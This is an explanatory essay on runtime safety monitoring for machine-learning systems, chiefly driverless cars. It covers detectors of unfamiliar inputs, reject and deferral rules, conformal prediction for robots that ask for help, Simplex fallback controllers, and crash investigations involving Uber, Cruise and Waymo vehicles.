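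Engineers might also let a detector adjust its own threshold as conditions change. *Self-Poisoning in Adaptive Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2026) proves that this requires an extra assumption if nobody labels the new inputs. If a detector's scores rise in November, the cause could be winter light on ordinary roads or a growing number of strange scenes. If both would produce the same scores, any automatic rule will set the same threshold for both. A threshold high enough to avoid false alarms from winter light will then let some strange scenes pass when they are the real cause.

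### Unfamiliar is not the same as unsafe

Even a perfect detector of unfamiliar inputs would only solve part of the problem, according to Guérin, Delmas and colleagues (2022), in *Out-Of-Distribution Detection Is Not All You Need*. They argue that a runtime monitor should catch a model's errors, whatever kind of input causes them. They define the scope of a model *f* as the set of inputs it gets right:

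*D*₍*f*₎ = {*x* : *f*(*x*) = correct answer for *x*}

An input outside this set is out-of-model-scope. The training distribution depends only on the data, but the scope also depends on the model, so two networks trained on the same images can have different scopes.

Unfamiliar inputs and the inputs a network gets wrong overlap only partly. Guérin and colleagues brightened photographs in steps and found that a network's accuracy fell from 94% on the originals to 80%, 55% and 38%. The photographs don't become unfamiliar at any obvious step. A detector that flagged every brightened photograph would reject a correct label in 80% of cases at the first step. It would also let through the roughly 6% of original photographs that the network mislabelled, because those are familiar.

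To see how much this matters, the researchers simulated a detector that flagged every unfamiliar image and no familiar ones. They tested it with 27 sets of unfamiliar images and two types of network. When the unfamiliar images showed new kinds of object, this perfect detector typically missed more than 7% of the network's errors. It missed more when the images showed familiar objects with a changed appearance, or when the researchers had altered the images to fool the network.

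The share of errors that a perfect detector would catch depends heavily on how many unfamiliar inputs the test contains, and it could be far smaller on a road. Suppose that one image in 10,000 is unfamiliar, and that a network mislabels every unfamiliar image and 6.3% of familiar ones. In a million images, it makes 100 errors on unfamiliar images and about 63,000 on familiar ones. The perfect detector would catch only the 100, which is fewer than 1 error in 600. Most of the errors it missed would probably be harmless, since a car sees each object in many successive images, but some might not be.

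Guérin and colleagues also found that the best monitor for detecting unfamiliar inputs was not always the best at catching errors. One easy improvement was to define what counts as normal for a monitor using only the training images that the network had labelled correctly. This raised the share of errors that a simple monitor caught from 75% to 77%, with almost no increase in wrongly rejected labels. *Can we Defend Against the Unknown?* (2024) also judges monitors by whether they reject wrong predictions and accept correct ones, however familiar the input.

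Researchers working on camera-based aircraft landing also distinguish between unfamiliar inputs and inputs the model gets wrong. *Unifying Runtime Monitoring Approaches for Safety-Critical Machine Learning* treats unfamiliarity as at best a rough guide to a model's errors. *Mechanistic Interpretability for Learning Assurance of a Vision-Based Landing System* (2026) proposes a monitor that checks inside the model for the features its prediction normally depends on. If those features are missing, the monitor would discard the prediction, even if the image looks ordinary and the model is confident.

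### Odd images and wrong diagnoses

Detecting unfamiliar images can be very different from detecting wrong diagnoses, as Anthony and Kamnitsas (2024) show in *Evaluating Reliability in Medical DNNs*. They trained classifiers on skin photographs with no rulers and breast ultrasound images with no written annotations. They then tested 16 detection methods on 478 images that did contain rulers or annotations, measuring how well each method picked out these images and how well it separated correct diagnoses from wrong ones.

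The table shows the AUROC of two methods with one type of network.

| Method and images | Spotting odd images | Predicting wrong diagnoses |
|---|---|---|
| Mahalanobis distance, ultrasound | 0.77 | 0.53 |
| Maximum softmax probability, ultrasound | 0.56 | 0.66 |
| Mahalanobis distance, skin | 0.77 | 0.62 |
| Maximum softmax probability, skin | 0.49 | 0.64 |

On ultrasound images, the method that was better at spotting annotations barely predicted mistakes. The difference was much smaller on skin photographs. The tests included only about 55 ordinary ultrasound images and 140 ordinary skin photographs, so small differences between methods mean little.

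Anthony and Kamnitsas also removed the ruler or annotation from each odd image and ran the network again. Some diagnoses had been correct only because of that mark, which may have happened to resemble a pattern the network associated with the right label. Such a diagnosis counts as a success in a test of accuracy, although the network could easily fail in a hospital that marks its images differently. Checking only for errors therefore can't fully replace checking for unfamiliar inputs.

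They recommend using both kinds of method, first discarding images that look odd and then diagnoses with low confidence. The remaining diagnoses were more accurate, and fewer of them depended on a ruler or annotation. But the combination also rejected many ordinary images. Each filter let 75% of them through, so if the filters worked independently, only 56% would pass both.

### Four kinds of situation

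The same distinction applies to a driverless car. In the table below, "safe" means the car can carry on as normal without harm. Each cell also gives the result a perfect detector of unfamiliar inputs would produce.

| | Safe to carry on | Unsafe to carry on |
|---|---|---|
| Familiar | A clear freeway lane in daylight. The detector correctly stays silent. | A traffic sign that was in the training data but that the model failed to learn. The detector stays silent and the car misreads the sign. |
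| Unfamiliar | A plastic bag blowing across the road. The detector raises a false alarm. | A half-closed lane beside a stopped police car. The detector correctly raises an alarm. |

Benchmarks for unfamiliarity test whether a detector can tell familiar inputs from unfamiliar ones, but a driverless car needs to tell dangerous situations from harmless ones. Adding pictures of plastic bags to the training data would make a bag in the road familiar without changing how dangerous it is. Engineers can look for signs that the model misreads by testing it on labelled images, because they know the right answers. They have no such answers for scenes that nobody has recorded, so a measure of unfamiliarity, though rough, may be the only warning available.

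Which column a situation belongs in also depends on what the car is doing. The half-closed lane is dangerous at 65 miles an hour and much less so at 10, but a score computed from a single camera image would be the same at both speeds.

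## How should a machine choose between continuing, slowing, asking and stopping?

The right response for a car depends on how harmful each possible mistake would be, as well as on how unfamiliar the situation is. In 1970 C. K. Chow worked out the best rule for a simple version of this choice, in which a program either gives its most likely answer or abstains.

Let a correct answer cost nothing, a wrong one cost 1 and abstaining cost *c*. If the most likely answer has probability *p* of being right, then

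expected cost of answering = 1 − *p*

expected cost of abstaining = *c*

The program should abstain when the chance of an error, 1 − *p*, exceeds *c*, the penalty for abstaining divided by the penalty for an error.

At the half-closed lane, the penalty might be 200 points for driving into a closed lane and 4 for stopping to ask. Then *c* = 4/200 = 0.02, so the car should carry on only if the lane is at least 98% likely to be open. At 95%, carrying on has an expected penalty of 0.05 × 200 = 10 points, which is more than the 4 for stopping. On a busy freeway, the penalty for stopping might be 20 points, because another vehicle could run into the back of the car. Then *c* = 0.10, and 95% is enough to carry on.

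The rule often works with rough probabilities. *Classification with Rejection Based on Cost-sensitive Classification* (2020) points out that when *c* is 0.2, a program with two possible answers only has to determine whether one of them is more than 80% likely, so estimates of 88% and 96% lead to the same decision. An error matters when it puts the estimate on the wrong side of the threshold. *Multiple Reject Thresholds for Improving Classification Reliability* (2000) shows that Chow's rule no longer gives the best balance of errors and abstentions when the probabilities are wrong. If the car's software computes 99% when the true figure is 90%, the car will carry on at an expected loss of 20 points, when stopping would have lost 4.

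*Machine Learning with a Reject Option* (Hendrickx, Perini and colleagues, 2021) distinguishes two reasons for abstaining, ambiguity and novelty. An input is ambiguous if more than one label could fit it. *Classification with Reject Option* (2025) defines an input as novel if it falls where there was little or no training data. Chow's rule suits ambiguous inputs. Engineers have least reason to trust *p* when an input is novel, so they also need a separate check for unfamiliarity.

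### What slowing down buys

A moving car has more choices than answering or abstaining. Its stopping distance is the distance it covers before the brakes act plus the distance it covers while braking:

*d* = *vt* + *v*²/(2*a*)

Here *v* is the speed, *t* the delay and *a* the deceleration. With a delay of 0.5 seconds and braking at 6 metres per second squared, a car travelling at 30 metres per second (108 kilometres an hour) needs 15 + 75 = 90 metres to stop. At 15 metres per second it needs 7.5 + 18.75, or about 26 metres. Halving the speed in this example cuts the distance by about 70%, because the braking part depends on the square of the speed.

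Slowing also gives the car more time to observe. If it detects the cones from 150 metres away and stays at 30 metres per second, it has 2 seconds before it must commit to stopping. If it immediately brakes to 15 metres per second, it reaches that speed after 3 seconds and about 71 metres, and then has another 3.5 seconds. That gives it 6.5 seconds to observe the scene instead of 2, and a closer view by the end. If the lane is open, the car has lost at most a little over 3 seconds, plus the time needed to speed up again.

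The costs from the freeway example show when slowing for a closer look is worthwhile. If the lane has a 5% chance of being closed, carrying on costs 10 points on average and stopping costs 20. If slowing costs 2 points and the closer view shows whether the lane is closed, the car stops only when it is, and the average cost is 2 + 0.05 × 20 = 3 points. If the car still cannot tell and carries on, the average cost is 12 points, slightly worse than not slowing. That figure does not include the benefit of crashing more slowly, since a crash at half the speed would involve a quarter of the energy.

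A mild response can also make sense when most alarms are false. Unfamiliar scenes are so rare on ordinary roads that perhaps one alarm in 500 is correct. If a crash counts as 1,000 points of harm and responding to a correct alarm prevents one, the average benefit per alarm is 2 points. That justifies easing off if doing so counts as 1 point of harm, but not braking hard if that counts as 20. However, a car that eased off 1,800 times an hour would never reach its normal speed, so graded responses make an accurate detector less critical but still necessary.

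Research has concentrated on the simpler choice of whether a system should act. *Adaptive Human-AI Collaboration* (2026), a review of systems that adjust how they work with people, found that researchers had done better at calibrating this choice than at calibrating how a system should act. Most of the work it covered studied the type of response and its timing separately.

### Asking when several answers remain

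A machine that can ask for help needs a rule for when to do so. One option is conformal prediction, which turns a model's probabilities into a set of answers that contains the right one at a guaranteed rate.

Engineers first collect *N* labelled cases that the model did not train on. They score each case as 1 minus the probability that the model gave to the correct answer, then sort the scores from smallest to largest. For an acceptable error rate of ε, *q* is the score in position (*N* + 1)(1 − ε), rounded up. For a new case, the prediction set contains every answer to which the model gives a probability of at least 1 − *q*.

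With nine cases and an accepted error rate of 20%, the cutoff is the eighth-smallest score, because (9 + 1) × 0.8 = 8. If that score is 0.65, the set keeps answers with a probability of at least 1 − 0.65 = 0.35. At the half-closed lane, a model might give 0.50 to driving on, 0.38 to changing lanes and 0.12 to waiting. Two answers remain, so the car should ask. On a clear road, the probabilities might be 0.85, 0.10 and 0.05. Only one answer remains, so the car has no reason to ask.

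The guarantee comes from ranking the scores. If the new case comes from the same source as the nine, its score is equally likely to take any of the ten places when all ten are sorted. The chance that it is no larger than the eighth-smallest of the nine is therefore at least 8 in 10, and whenever this happens the right answer is in the set. The guarantee holds even if the model's probabilities are inaccurate, though a poor model produces larger sets.

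Ren, Dixit and colleagues (2023), in *Robots That Ask For Help*, applied this to robots that follow instructions in ordinary language. Someone might tell a robot to put "the bowl" in the microwave when a plastic bowl and a metal one are on the counter. In their method, KnowNo, a language model writes four possible next steps, and the software adds a fifth, "an option not listed here". The model gives each a probability, and conformal prediction removes the unlikely ones. If only one step remains, the robot carries it out; otherwise it asks a person to choose.

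Most tasks take more than one step, and errors accumulate, so KnowNo calibrates on whole sequences. It scores each sequence by the lowest probability the model gave to any correct step.

In one test, a robot arm sorted toy food according to a simulated person's preferences, only some of which were available to the model. The target was to succeed in 75% of trials. The robot succeeded in 74%, compared with 38% when it never asked for help, but it asked at 58% of steps and at least once in 92% of trials. A simpler method, which added up the probabilities of the most likely options until the total passed a cutoff, had about the same success rate but asked at 72% of steps.

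In an office kitchen, a mobile robot chose a correct plan 87% of the time, against a target of 85%, but completed only 76% of the tasks. The guarantee covers the robot's choice of step, not its ability to carry it out. When GPT-3.5, which was biased towards certain answer letters, replaced the original language model, the share of correct plans stayed at 87%, but the rate of asking rose from 67% to 86%.

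The guarantee applies only if new cases come from the same distribution as the 400 calibration cases Ren and colleagues used. In an unfamiliar kitchen, the model might give a wrong step a probability of 0.99. The set would then contain only that step, and the robot would act without asking. The fifth option helps only if the model gives it enough probability to stay in the set. KnowNo is a good way to handle ambiguous instructions, but it offers no guarantee when the situation is new.

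The guarantee also holds only on average across scenes. If 5% of the scenes involved a metal bowl, a robot could get every one of those wrong and still meet a target of 85%. The guarantee also holds only if the person answers correctly, which the researchers assumed.

### Harm that nobody can undo

An average success rate is a poor target when one mistake can be irreversible. With most learning methods, the system tries actions and learns from the results, which works only if it can recover from its errors. In two lines of theoretical work, the agent can instead ask a mentor, either a person or a program known to be safe, to choose an action.

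*Pessimism About Unknown Unknowns Inspires Conservatism* (Cohen and Hutter, 2020) describes an agent that plans for the worst case. It holds many models of how the world might work and assigns each a probability, which it updates as evidence comes in. It selects the most probable models until their combined probability exceeds a threshold β, then chooses the plan with the best worst-case result across those models.

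For example, an agent might assign a 70% probability to the lane being open, 26% to it being closed and 4% to the officer being about to send traffic across. With β at 95%, it considers only the first two possibilities, which total 96%. If carrying on earns 1 when the lane is open and 0 when it is closed, while slowing earns 0.8 and 0.6, the agent slows because the worst case is 0.6 rather than 0. It asks for the mentor's help when even its best plan has a worst case of zero, or when it estimates that the mentor would do better by more than a randomly chosen margin.

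The main safety result concerns any event *E* that has never happened. Among the agent's models is one that matches the real world exactly until *E* happens, after which all reward stops forever. No observation can count against this model relative to the true one while *E* has not happened. A sufficiently pessimistic agent therefore keeps it under consideration and avoids *E*, even if nobody has told the agent that *E* is bad or described it. Cohen and Hutter prove that

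P(the agent causes *E* for the first time) ≤ (1 − β)/*w*,

where *w* is the agent's initial belief in that model. They also prove that the agent eventually performs at least as well as the mentor and that its rate of asking falls towards zero.

For this to work, the agent's models must include the true world, and a program with limited computing power must be able to tell whether *E* has happened. Lehman and colleagues objected that Bayesian methods require someone to define the possibilities beforehand. Cohen and Hutter largely meet this objection by allowing an enormous class of models, but in practice nobody could compute the agent's beliefs over so many models.

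The required pessimism can also be extreme. If *w* is 1 in 100,000, keeping the risk below 1% requires a β of 0.9999999. Letting the mentor act for a long time first would help by strengthening the agent's belief in the true world. The result applies to useful novelties as well as harmful ones. There is also no limit on how many questions the agent might ask before it starts asking less often.

*Avoiding Catastrophe in Online Learning by Asking for Help* (Plaut, Zhu and Russell, 2024) gives a method based on distance instead of a full set of world models. It measures success by multiplying the chances of avoiding catastrophe at each step. A low average risk is not enough, because a machine that is 99.9% safe at every decision has only a 37% chance of getting through 1,000 decisions without a catastrophe.

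They also assume that advice carries over to similar situations. If *x* and *x*′ are two situations, using the advice for *x*′ in *x* may change the chance of avoiding catastrophe by at most

*L* × (distance between *x* and *x*′),

for some constant *L*. With *L* at 0.1 and a distance of 0.02, the loss is at most 0.2 percentage points.

They prove that the problem is unsolvable in general, even with this assumption. If all situations are divided into many sections, and the safe action in one is no guide to the safe action in another, an agent that asks rarely will reach most sections without having asked there and will have to guess. The small risks from its wrong guesses compound until catastrophe is almost certain, even though the mentor would have been perfectly safe.

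The problem becomes solvable if the mentor's policy also belongs to a class simple enough to learn. The agent then takes the action it has learned if the mentor recommended that action in a similar situation, and otherwise asks the mentor. As the planned number of steps grows, the agent's total risk approaches the mentor's, and the share of steps at which it asks approaches zero.

*Safe Learning Under Irreversible Dynamics via Asking for Help* (Plaut, Liévano-Karim and colleagues, 2025) extends this to agents that must also earn reward. If one of two untried actions leads to lasting success and the other to lasting failure, an agent cannot work out which to try, however capable it is, but a mentor can tell it.

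The cost is the number of questions. Ignoring constant factors, the guarantee allows *T* steps to involve up to

*T*^((2*n*+1)/(2*n*+2))

questions, where *n* is the number of features that describe a situation. For a million steps, that is about 32,000 questions with one feature, 530,000 with ten and 930,000 with 100. A camera image has far more than 100 features, though giving the agent some examples to start with could reduce the number. The agent must also measure distances between situations perfectly, which Plaut and colleagues compare to having a perfect detector of unfamiliar inputs. They write that the algorithm is not ready for practical use.

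Both proposals suggest that an agent can be cautious without becoming useless if good help is available. They also assume that the situation doesn't change while the agent waits for the mentor's answer. A car moving at 30 metres per second travels 150 metres in the five seconds someone might take to reply, so it would have to slow down before asking.

### When a person would do better

Asking makes sense only if the person is likely to do better than the machine. In learned deferral, a system learns from examples both how to do a task and when to hand it to someone else. *Uncertainty Quantification for LLM Agents* (2026) explains how the best rule differs from Chow's. The system should hand over when

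expected loss of the model > expected loss of the person + cost of asking.

Suppose a model has a 10% chance of error, a person has a 2% chance, and asking the person is itself as bad as a 5% chance of error. The model should ask, because 10 is more than 2 plus 5. In thick fog, the model might have a 30% chance of error and a remote operator watching the same camera a 28% chance. The model is now much less certain, but it should not ask, because 30 is less than 28 plus 5. A car in this position would do better to slow down.

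The same paper notes that handing over control early is more valuable when early mistakes are irreversible. It also separates deferral from clarification, in which the agent asks a question but keeps control. The best question is the one whose answer would most improve the decision, even if the agent is less sure about something else. If a car cannot identify a piece of roadwork machinery, for example, asking whether it may drive past would be more useful than asking what the machine is.

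People differ in what they are good at, and their performance changes over time. *Online Learning-to-Defer with Varying Experts* (2026) tested a method that learns which expert to ask, using labels that people had given to small photographs. The method was more accurate than asking a random expert whenever the classifier's confidence was below 50%. In *Learning to Defer under Expert Drift*, Mou and Wynn (2026) let the system account for an expert's recent performance, since fatigue can make people less reliable. This improved decisions in image classification, medical diagnosis and hate speech detection.

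These methods still use past cases to learn when a person's help is worth having. *Beyond Augmented-Action Surrogates for Multi-Expert Learning-to-Defer* (2026) states that its theory assumes a fixed distribution of cases and does not cover changes in the experts' behaviour. In an unfamiliar situation, a system could misjudge both its own chance of error and the person's.

A person's attention is also limited. *When Should AI Agents Ask?* (2026) models software agents that share one person's attention and can either search for missing information or ask for it. An agent with other work to do may benefit from asking sooner, because the person can reply while it works, but this demands more of the person. *SAFETY SENTRY* (2026), which has an agent choose between acting, asking and refusing, cites older research showing that frequent requests for confirmation cause alarm fatigue. People then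 start approving requests without checking them, and asking more often no longer makes the system safer.

### Delayed braking in Tempe

Engineers who worry about false alarms can make a machine respond too late. On the evening of 18 March 2018, an Uber test car running the company's own driving software killed a woman pushing a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. The US National Transportation Safety Board's investigation report, *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019), sets out what the software did at each moment.

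The car was travelling at about 44 miles an hour (20 metres per second) when it first detected the woman, 5.6 seconds before the impact. The software switched between classifying her as "vehicle", "bicycle" and "other", but never classified her as a pedestrian. Each time the label changed, it discarded its record of where she had been, so it could not determine that she was crossing the road. It predicted that she would either stay still or move along the next lane.

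The car was 74 metres away with 3.9 seconds left. It could have stopped in about 43 metres by braking at 6 metres per second squared after a 0.5-second delay. Even braking at just over 3 metres per second squared would have been enough.

The software recognised an emergency only 1.2 seconds before the impact. Uber had defined an emergency as a situation that required very hard or abrupt braking, including any braking above 7 metres per second squared. In an emergency, the software did not brake for one second while it checked the hazard or the operator took over. Uber told investigators it had added this delay, known as "action suppression", because false alarms could cause extreme and unnecessary manoeuvres. The software did not alert the operator when the delay began.

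After that second, the permitted braking could no longer prevent a collision. The system was designed in that case to sound a warning and slow gradually, rather than brake as hard as possible to lessen the impact. The warning came 0.2 seconds before the car hit the woman at 39 miles an hour.

Uber had some reason to worry about needless braking. Other vehicles had run into the back of its test cars in 25 of the fleet's 37 earlier crashes and incidents, although such collisions have many causes. But the danger of a false alarm depends on how the car responds. Easing off when the software kept relabelling an object near the lane would have been much less risky than an emergency stop. It would have been less useful overall if labels changed often on ordinary drives, because the car might then have slowed constantly.

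Even without the one-second delay, the car might not have stopped in time. When the software recognised the emergency, the car was roughly 22 metres from the woman and needed about 27 metres to stop, braking at 7 metres per second squared. Slowing could still have saved her by giving her time to get out of the way. Volvo, which made the car, simulated how its own emergency braking system would have responded to 20 variations of her movements. That system would have started braking 1.4 seconds before the impact, and in 17 variations this would have given her time to walk clear. In the other three, the car would have hit her at less than 10 miles an hour. The simulation assumed that the sensors worked perfectly.

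Volvo's system was off that night because Uber's design disabled it whenever Uber's software was driving. The companies considered the two systems incompatible because their radars used the same frequencies and the brakes had no way to prioritise conflicting commands.

The NTSB found that the probable cause was the operator's failure to watch the road because she was distracted by her phone, and listed Uber's poor safety management among the contributing factors. She had been looking down towards the centre console for 34% of the time the car was moving on public roads. The investigators concluded that an attentive operator would probably have had time to avoid the crash or reduce its severity. Uber's design relied on her as the main safeguard in an emergency, but people tend to become less attentive during long periods of supervising a machine that usually works.

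After the crash, Uber changed the software to brake as hard as its limits allowed even when it could not prevent a collision. Uber also made the software keep an object's tracking history when the object's label changed, and made Volvo's emergency braking available while Uber's software was driving.

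## What makes a fallback safe, and when is stopping itself dangerous?

By the time Uber's software detected an emergency in Tempe, the braking it allowed could no longer stop the car before it reached the woman. Simplex, a design from control engineering, aims to prevent this by switching to a simple, trusted response while that response can still work. It is a form of runtime assurance, the practice of checking a controller's actions as the machine runs.

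### The last safe moment to switch

Hobbs, Mote and colleagues (2021), in *Run Time Assurance for Safety-Critical Systems*, describe a machine with two controllers. The primary controller, which might be a neural network or a human pilot, does the job well, but nobody has proved it safe. The backup controller does something much simpler, such as braking hard. A monitor checks each action that the primary controller proposes, and a switch either allows the action or transfers control to the backup.

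Splitting the work this way helps because complex controllers are hard to prove safe. Commercial aviation classes a failure as "extremely improbable" if it happens about once in a billion flight hours. That is roughly 114,000 years, far too long to check by test flying. Engineers can analyse a short braking routine and a switch much more thoroughly than a complex controller, and they don't have to repeat the analysis each time someone retrains the neural network.

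The monitor has to act before anything goes wrong. A car two feet from a wall at 100 miles an hour hasn't hit anything yet, but no controller could stop it in time. The monitor therefore needs a definition of the recovery region, the set of all states from which the backup controller can reach a safe condition without breaking a safety limit on the way. Engineers find this region by reachability analysis, which calculates every state a machine could reach from a given start, within the limits of its brakes, engine and steering.

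For a car heading straight for a wall, the recovery region has a simple formula. If the car is *d* metres from the wall, moving at speed *v*, and the backup brakes at *a* metres per second squared, the car can recover as long as

*v*²/(2*a*) ≤ *d*.

At 20 metres per second (72 kilometres an hour), with braking at 5 metres per second squared, the car needs 400/10 = 40 metres to stop. Suppose the monitor runs ten times a second and predicts where each proposed action would leave the car at the next check. The action goes ahead if the predicted state is inside the recovery region; otherwise, the car brakes.

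The car starts 100 metres from the wall and holds its speed, covering 2 metres between checks. At 42 metres, the monitor predicts that the car will be 40 metres from the wall at the next check, which is just enough room to stop, so the car carries on. At 40 metres, it predicts 38, which is too little, so the backup takes over and the car stops at the wall. The last safe moment to switch is therefore 3 seconds after the start. If the switch came a tenth of a second late, the car would hit the wall at 16 kilometres an hour. If it came half a second late, the car would hit at 36 kilometres an hour.

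The monitor's decision depends on the proposed action as well as the car's position. If the primary controller proposed accelerating at 2 metres per second squared from 42 metres, the car would be moving at 20.2 metres per second by the next check. It would then need 40.8 metres to stop but have slightly less than 40 metres left, so the monitor would reject the action.

A car that starts inside the recovery region stays there, because every action that passes the check keeps it in the region, and so does braking.

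Most machines are too complicated for a formula like this, so the software can instead simulate the backup manoeuvre at every check and see whether it ends safely. Hobbs and colleagues point out that the backup controller can then be unproven, because if it fails to find a new safe path, the machine follows the last one that passed the check.

If the recovery region is smaller than necessary, the switch intervenes too often. Jäger, Friedrich and colleagues (2026) addressed this problem for mobile robots in *Context-dependent Runtime Construction of Safe Regions of Attraction from Design-Time Identification*. Their software builds a recovery region for the current conditions and chooses among several trusted controllers, which gives the unproven primary controller more room to operate. In their tests, the design kept the robot safe when they introduced faults and when the primary controller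 had learned by imitating examples.

### What the guarantee depends on

The guarantee holds whatever the primary controller does, which gives Simplex an advantage over detectors of unfamiliar inputs. If a strange image makes a neural network command full acceleration towards a wall, the monitor rejects the command because of the car's speed and distance from the wall, so the car doesn't need to detect that the image was strange.

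However, the monitor enforces only the limits somebody has written down. The limit "do not hit anything solid" would keep a car from striking the cones at the half-closed lane, but "do not enter a closed lane" is much harder to enforce because the software would first have to work out that the lane was closed.

The monitor also needs a correct model of how the machine moves. If the road to the wall is wet and the brakes can slow the car at only 4 metres per second squared, it needs 50 metres to stop instead of 40. It would start braking at 40 metres as before and hit the wall at 32 kilometres an hour. Engineers can plan for the weaker brakes, or compute the range of paths the car might take, but on a dry road the car would then brake 10 metres earlier than necessary.

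A third requirement is that the alarm comes in time, which depends on the monitor having accurate information about where obstacles are. *Towards Safe World Models* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) describes a hypothetical robot that loses track of a partly hidden obstacle. Its model predicts a clear path, its planner chooses that path, and there may be too little time to stop once the error becomes apparent. A monitor that relied on the same record of obstacles would also approve the path.

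One cautious remedy is to treat any space the sensors cannot see as occupied. A car with a clear view of only 30 metres and braking of 5 metres per second squared could then drive at no more than 62 kilometres an hour, ignoring any delay before it brakes. The same calculation can set a speed that keeps a safe stop available while a slower reasoning model interprets the scene.

These assumptions usually rest on the operational design domain. Hodge and colleagues warn that safety guarantees no longer hold once a system leaves that domain, and that in complex surroundings it is hard to tell when it has left. A Simplex system therefore reduces but does not remove the need to detect unfamiliar situations.

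The last requirement is a safe state to end in. A car or a helicopter can come to rest. An ordinary aeroplane has to keep moving to stay in the air, so its safe state might be a circle it can keep flying without hitting anything. A spacecraft's might be a safe orbit. Even these states do not always last. In one spacecraft example, Hobbs and colleagues count running out of fuel as breaking a safety limit, alongside coming too close to another craft.

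### A fighter jet that pulls up by itself

In May 2016 a student pilot passed out in an F-16 fighter over Arizona while turning at nearly nine times the force of gravity. The aircraft dived from over 17,000 feet to less than 8,000 in under ten seconds, while the instructor shouted over the radio for the student to recover. The Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance System (Auto GCAS) then rolled the wings level and pulled up, less than 3,000 feet above the ground.

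Auto GCAS is a Simplex system with a human pilot as the primary controller. It repeatedly predicts the path the aircraft would follow if it began a recovery now, and compares it with a stored map of the terrain. If the path would come too close to the ground, the system starts the recovery. On the F-16 the recovery is always the same manoeuvre, a roll to level the wings and a pull-up at five times the force of gravity. Engineers could verify one fixed manoeuvre in advance, and pilots trusted it because it matched their training.

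Lockheed Martin's *Auto GCAS* credits the system with saving 12 aircraft and 13 pilots since late 2014, while the Air Force Research Laboratory's *Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance* puts the figures at 11 and 12. Both organisations helped to develop the system. Their counts do not show how often it intervened needlessly. The laboratory also estimates that the system can prevent 98% of F-16 deaths in which a pilot flies a working aircraft into the ground. These make up 75% of all F-16 deaths. The U.S. Air Force's *Airmen work on the life-saving automatic ground collision avoidance system* (2026) reports that the Air Force was still extending and upgrading the system in 2026.

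The designers ranked preventing collisions third, after doing no harm and not interfering with the pilot. Hobbs and colleagues report that this order proved critical to the system's acceptance. One pilot said that a single false recovery would probably make pilots turn the system off.

To learn when a recovery would stop feeling like interference, researchers had pilots fly at the ground and pull up when they became uncomfortable. From the results, the designers decided that a recovery would not be a nuisance if it began with less than 1.5 seconds left. Recovering this late is safe only because the system has an accurate model of the aircraft and a detailed map.

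"Do no harm" covers cases where the recovery itself would be dangerous. Auto GCAS must not start a recovery during aerial refuelling, when the aircraft is flying too slowly for the manoeuvre, or when a component it depends on has failed. For example, if the instrument that measures the aircraft's orientation were faulty, the system might roll the aircraft upside down and pull it into the ground. The system therefore has to check its information before it acts.

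Auto GCAS also ends its recovery as soon as the aircraft will clear the terrain, on the assumption that the pilot will resume flying. A driverless car has nobody on board to take over, so its fallback has to end in a state that stays safe without help.

### The minimal risk condition

For driverless vehicles, this final state is called the minimal risk condition. Philip Koopman (2024) points out in *Anatomy of a Robotaxi Crash* that, despite the name, the definition in J3016, published by the engineering body SAE, does not require the risk to be as low as possible. It describes a stable stop meant to reduce the risk of a crash, and J3016 excludes safety from its scope.

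A car can reach a minimal risk condition in places that differ greatly in danger, such as a parking bay or the middle lane of a freeway, so companies have to decide which kind of stop suits which problem. The driverless-taxi company Cruise used a scale of five "degraded states", according to an investigation report it filed with a California regulator (Cruise, 2024).

| State | What has gone wrong | What the car does |
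|---|---|---|
| 1 | A harmless fault | Carries on until the end of the shift |
| 2 | A tolerable fault in a safety system | Finishes the trip, under stricter limits if necessary, then returns for repair |
| 3 | A fault that puts its ability to drive at risk | Pulls over to a safe place at the roadside |
| 4 | Partial loss of the main driving system | Slows gradually to a stop, steering clear of places such as intersections |
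| 5 | Total loss of the main driving system | Stops quickly in its lane |

The scale is sensible because a car that has lost more of its abilities attempts less. But it ranks only faults in the car and doesn't account for the car's surroundings. A car with no faults can still be in a place where any movement would be dangerous.

### A pullover that dragged a pedestrian

On the evening of 2 October 2023, an empty Cruise car crossed an intersection in San Francisco alongside a Nissan driven by a person. A woman had walked into the crosswalk ahead against the signal, and she was in the Nissan's lane when oncoming traffic blocked her way. The Nissan hit her at about 22 miles an hour and threw her in front of the Cruise car.

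The Cruise car was moving at 19 miles an hour and braked a quarter of a second before it struck the woman. Its front wheel ran over her, and it stopped 1.78 seconds after the impact. About a twentieth of a second later it began to pull over with her trapped underneath, dragging her about 20 feet (6 metres) at up to 7.7 miles an hour.

The engineering consultancy Exponent analysed the car's data for an investigation commissioned by Cruise and its owner, General Motors. Exponent found no sign that the car was in a degraded state just before the crash. The car pulled over mainly because its software misclassified the collision. The software could respond with an emergency stop or a stop in the outermost lane. It had lost accurate track of the woman's position just before the impact, so it registered a collision with the side of the car and selected the stop in the outermost lane.

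The car was already in that lane. The map had the lane's edge in the wrong place, so the software classified the car's position as unsuitable for stopping and moved the car on. If either the map or the record of the collision had been right, the car would probably have stayed where it was.

The software was wrong about where the woman was. It did not need to identify her as a person, because Cruise had programmed its cars to treat any object that was not a vehicle as a possible pedestrian after a collision, which was a reasonable precaution. A camera on the left of the car showed her feet and lower legs throughout, but the software detected them only briefly and never classified or tracked them.

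A much simpler check ended the pullover. The woman's body resisted the car's movement, so one wheel turned at a different rate from the others, and this mismatch put the car into a degraded state 5.8 seconds after the impact. It came to rest three seconds later. Without this check, Koopman notes, the car might have dragged her up to 100 feet. The check detected only that the car wasn't moving as it should, not that anyone was under it.

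Exponent concluded that an attentive human driver would probably have hit the woman too, but would have known that something had been hit and would not have driven on without investigating. Koopman is more critical of the car's behaviour before the impact. Its software had predicted the paths of the woman and the Nissan and checked whether either would cross the car's path, but did not check whether they would hit each other. Braking when she landed in the lane, 0.78 seconds before the impact, would have avoided contact.

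Koopman argues that after a collision, a car should not move until it has located every nearby pedestrian, including any who may be underneath it, and that it should wait briefly for remote staff. Cruise's remote staff connected within five seconds of the impact and could see and hear what had happened, but the car had already begun to pull over. If it had waited a few seconds, it probably would not have dragged the pedestrian.

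In Simplex terms, the pullover was a backup manoeuvre that relied on false information about the car's surroundings. Pulling over is often right, since another vehicle can run into a car that stops in a traffic lane. But the car has to drive to pull over, so it must know whether its path is clear and what is touching it. Staying still requires much less information. Koopman suggests that the design may have been a response to earlier criticism of Cruise cars for stopping and blocking traffic.

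### Stalled cars in a power cut

On 20 December 2025, a fire at a substation cut power to about 130,000 homes and businesses in San Francisco and left many traffic lights dark. Fortune (2025) described videos of Waymo's driverless cars during the power cut. Some stopped at dark signals with hazard lights flashing and did not cross. Others stopped in the middle of intersections, and drivers had to swerve around them.

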